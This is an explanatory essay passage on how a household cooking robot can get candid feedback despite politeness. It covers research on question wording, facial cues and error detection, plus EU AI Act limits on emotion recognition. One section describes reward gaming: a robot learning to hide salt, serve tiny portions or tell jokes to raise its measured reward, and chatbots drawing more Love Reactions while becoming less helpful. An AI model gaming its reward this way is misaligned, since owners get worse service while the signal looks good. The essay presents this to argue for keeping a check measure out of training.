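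People also tire of giving feedback, and tend to stop once a machine's performance satisfies them. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot could counter this with reminders, using the same kind of Space Invaders game as in *REACT*. In two of the six games, the robot reminded the 71 players to give feedback, either so that "I am a better player" or so that "we are a better team". The reminder came either before or after the robot first crossed the screen to help them. The results suggest that reminders can affect how much feedback people give, that their timing affects when people give it, and that the choice between "I" and "we" affects how people feel about the robot and about giving feedback. But more feedback isn't necessarily more candid, since a reminder doesn't make it easier to press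 the key for "bad job".

### Making criticism easy

The wording of a question can make people more candid. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues compared three ways of asking in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2018). A prospective tenant could ask a landlord "How are the neighbors?", "The neighbors are quiet, right?" or "How noisy are the neighbors?" The last question assumes a problem. In one experiment, questions of this kind led people to admit to more undesirable behaviour at work than the other two kinds did. In another, they drew out more unfavourable information in face-to-face recruitment meetings.

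By analogy, "what should I change about the stew?" should get more criticism than "how was dinner?" or "you liked it, didn't you?" But the people in these experiments had something to gain by hiding the truth. Minson and colleagues found that they answered questions like the first more honestly because such questions made the asker seem knowledgeable and assertive, and so presumably harder to fool. A polite diner isn't trying to deceive anyone for gain, so if the question helps at dinner, it is probably because it gives them permission to criticise.

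Questions that assume a problem also have drawbacks. In a further experiment, people thought worse of someone who asked assertive questions about uncommon behaviour. Such questions can also suggest an answer. Minson and colleagues cite Elizabeth Loftus's research on memory, in which people who had watched a film of a car were more likely to remember a barn that wasn't there if an earlier question had mentioned one. An owner who enjoyed the stew might likewise invent a fault to be helpful. Asking "More salt, less salt or the same?" avoids this because all three answers are equally easy to give and none insults the cook.

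A robot can also learn what to change by asking specific questions. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) showed people two routes that a simulated robot could take through a corridor with pedestrians. People chose the route they preferred and could explain why in writing. One person might prefer a route even though the robot came too close to a group. If the robot learned only from that choice, it would treat the whole route as good, including the part the person disliked.

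In this method, a language model turns the explanation into a list of features, such as speed or distance from people, and labels each one as liked or disliked and as high or low. The software then finds the part of the route where that feature was highest or lowest and adjusts the reward for that part. In the kitchen, "I'd have Tuesday's stew again, but the lentils were hard" would let the robot keep the recipe and cook the lentils longer.

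Asking an owner to compare two dinners may also reduce politeness. The men in Bangalore favoured whichever phone the interviewer called hers, but the robot cooked both Tuesday's stew and Wednesday's, so the owner can't flatter it by choosing one. An owner whose partner picked Wednesday's recipe may still choose that stew to please the partner.

A private rating helps with that, because the partner doesn't hear the answer. If the owner gives it on a phone the next morning, they will also have had time to think it over, and perhaps to check their blood pressure. But they may have forgotten the details, or may not bother to answer. Even in private, the owner may also want to be kind to the robot itself, and Heyselaar's results suggest that moving the question to another device wouldn't help much with that.

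### Using the face only to choose the moment

Facial expressions too unreliable to serve as a reward can still help a robot decide when to ask the user. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. Software tracked the user's facial movements and detected remarks such as "you missed it". If the user seemed, from their face, to be reacting to an error for more than half of a four-second window, and the arm had moved within the last three seconds, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" It treated the event as an error only if the user confirmed it.

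Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used a version that waited for them to report errors. When people and the robot built a bench together, both versions found every error, but the one that asked took 9.0 seconds on average and the other took 11.2. When people had the robot pack boxes, the asking version found all the errors and the other found 92%. Faces and remarks first alerted the robot to 38.5% of the errors in the first task and 53.8% in the second, and users reported the rest. Median satisfaction with how the robot handled errors in the bench task was 6.25 on a seven-point scale when it asked and 5 when it didn't.

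One participant hadn't planned to report an error because they doubted that the robot could fix it, but they did when the robot asked. Another said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong", and was relieved when the robot detected the error itself. Participants also responded well to unnecessary questions, but each session lasted only about 50 minutes, and they might feel differently after a year of use.

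These errors were mostly obvious, such as fetching the wrong pipe, so nobody had to admit disliking anything. "Is everything going according to plan?" is close to what Minson and colleagues classify as a question that assumes there is no problem. Stiber and colleagues chose such wording so that people wouldn't come to think of the robot as prone to errors. The wording worked for pipes, but a polite diner who disliked the food could easily answer "yes".

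False alarms do much less harm if the robot asks about flagged dinners instead of dropping the recipes, because each one leads only to an unnecessary question. In the earlier example, the detector that is right 68% of the time caught about 14 of the 20 dinners with hidden displeasure and raised about 26 false alarms. Asking about 40 dinners chosen at random would catch only about 8 of the 20. Even so, asking after two dinners in every five is a lot, so the robot should save its questions for dishes it expects to cook again.

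If smiles earn no reward, the robot also has less reason to tell jokes. It still has some reason, because a cheerful owner triggers fewer questions, which may mean fewer complaints. The designer can counter this by adding some questions at random times, on a schedule that training can't alter. The answers would also show how often the camera failed to detect the owner's displeasure.

### One person's usual smile

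The robot will choose better moments if it compares the owner's face with how that person usually looks. Suppose one owner's smiles average 20 on a 100-point scale and another's average 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the first owner smiles at 20 and the second at 40, the second smile is twice as strong, but it is two standard deviations below that owner's average, while the first is typical for its owner.

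Stiber and colleagues' robot made a simple adjustment of this kind. When a user said all was well, the robot temporarily needed stronger evidence before asking again, then gradually returned to its original setting. This keeps it from repeatedly questioning somebody who frowns while concentrating. The robot doesn't build a lasting picture of that person, a step the researchers leave to future work.

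A robot has to keep updating its baseline for a person's expressions, because they fade as the person gets used to it. But a baseline that adapts quickly can hide a real decline. If the cooking gets slightly worse every week and the owner smiles slightly less, the robot will treat each new level as normal. A baseline also only shows that an expression is unusual for that person. The robot needs some candid answers to learn whether an unusually flat smile means dislike, tiredness or a bad day at work.

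### What the owner does later

Later behaviour can show whether the robot read the owner correctly. The owner may ask for the stew again, correct the recipe, or take it off next week's plan. Eating a disliked stew every week takes more effort than praising it once, so politeness probably affects these actions less than it affects a compliment.

Suppose the robot was 80% sure that the owner liked each of 50 dishes. If its confidence was justified, the owner liked about 40 of them. If the robot later offers each dish privately as one of several choices and the owner rejects 25, it has probably been reading too much into their praise and smiles. But the owner may also have rejected some dishes they like because they wanted variety.

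Behaviour doesn't always show what the owner would want on reflection, since even someone on a low-salt diet may reach for the salt. The robot also influences the behaviour it observes. It could stop people from adding salt by hiding it, or avoid leftovers by serving tiny portions. If added salt and leftovers become part of the reward, the robot may learn such tricks in training. Similarly, Love Reactions to Meta's chatbots rose while the chatbots became less helpful. It is therefore safer to keep at least one measure out of training and use it only as a check.

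### The wish to stay polite

Reading the face is open to objection even when the robot does it well. An owner who smiles through a bad dinner has decided what to tell the people around them, perhaps to protect their partner, keep the evening pleasant, or avoid discussing it. A robot that looks for the feeling behind the smile overrides that decision, and an owner who wants to keep that feeling private will have to control their face at home.

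Nobody thinks a friend does wrong by noticing a forced smile, but a robot that reads faces can expose its owner in ways a friend wouldn't. It could keep a recording of every dinner for a year and send it to a company. Friends also know when to pretend they haven't noticed, whereas a robot might ask "was it the lentils?" in front of the person who chose them and reveal what its owner was hiding.

Another reply is that some people want the robot to notice disapproval they haven't voiced. The participant who felt relieved when the robot arm discovered its own mistake was spared an awkward conversation, and an owner who hates confrontation may be glad if dinners improve without one. This is a good argument for letting people choose to have their faces read, but a weak one for reading everyone's, particularly since guests and children at the table may not have agreed to it.

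Asking respects the owner's decision better than inferring does, because the owner can decline to answer or repeat the polite answer. If they repeat it, the robot should usually accept it. When someone dislikes lentils but loves the person who chose them, "It's fine, keep making it" may be a true statement of what they want for dinner.

### European rules on reading emotions

EU law already limits some of these designs. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret it, but these aren't binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out.

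According to the guidelines, observing that a person is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. An employer may not use AI to infer from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is unhappy with customers. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, and the guidelines say that calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban. A robot rewarded for each smile is probably inferring an emotion in the guidelines' sense if the smile is meant to stand for approval, even though a designer might argue that the robot only counts smiles.

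The ban covers only inferring emotion from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, and not from written text. A system at work could therefore analyse the words "it's lovely" if an employee typed them, but not the employee's tone if they were spoken.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, online meetings and job interviews. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger, but not its customers'. A language-learning app may read its users' emotions if they choose the app themselves, but not if their school requires it. By the same reasoning, a robot in a staff canteen probably wouldn't be allowed to learn from employees' faces. A household robot might also have to ignore a paid carer's face, because the owner's home is the carer's workplace.

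The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for treatment, as well as help for people who are autistic, blind or deaf. It doesn't cover general monitoring of stress, burnout or job satisfaction. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't apply to a system that warns a sleepy driver.

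The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions but has a different main purpose, such as transcribing meetings. An office assistant that inferred rewards from users' expressions while doing other work would raise the same question.

Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The special duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because technical standards weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment left the ban on inferring emotions in place. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026. These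 generally require organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

Data protection law also applies, including to customers the ban doesn't protect. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the rules by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop this analysis.
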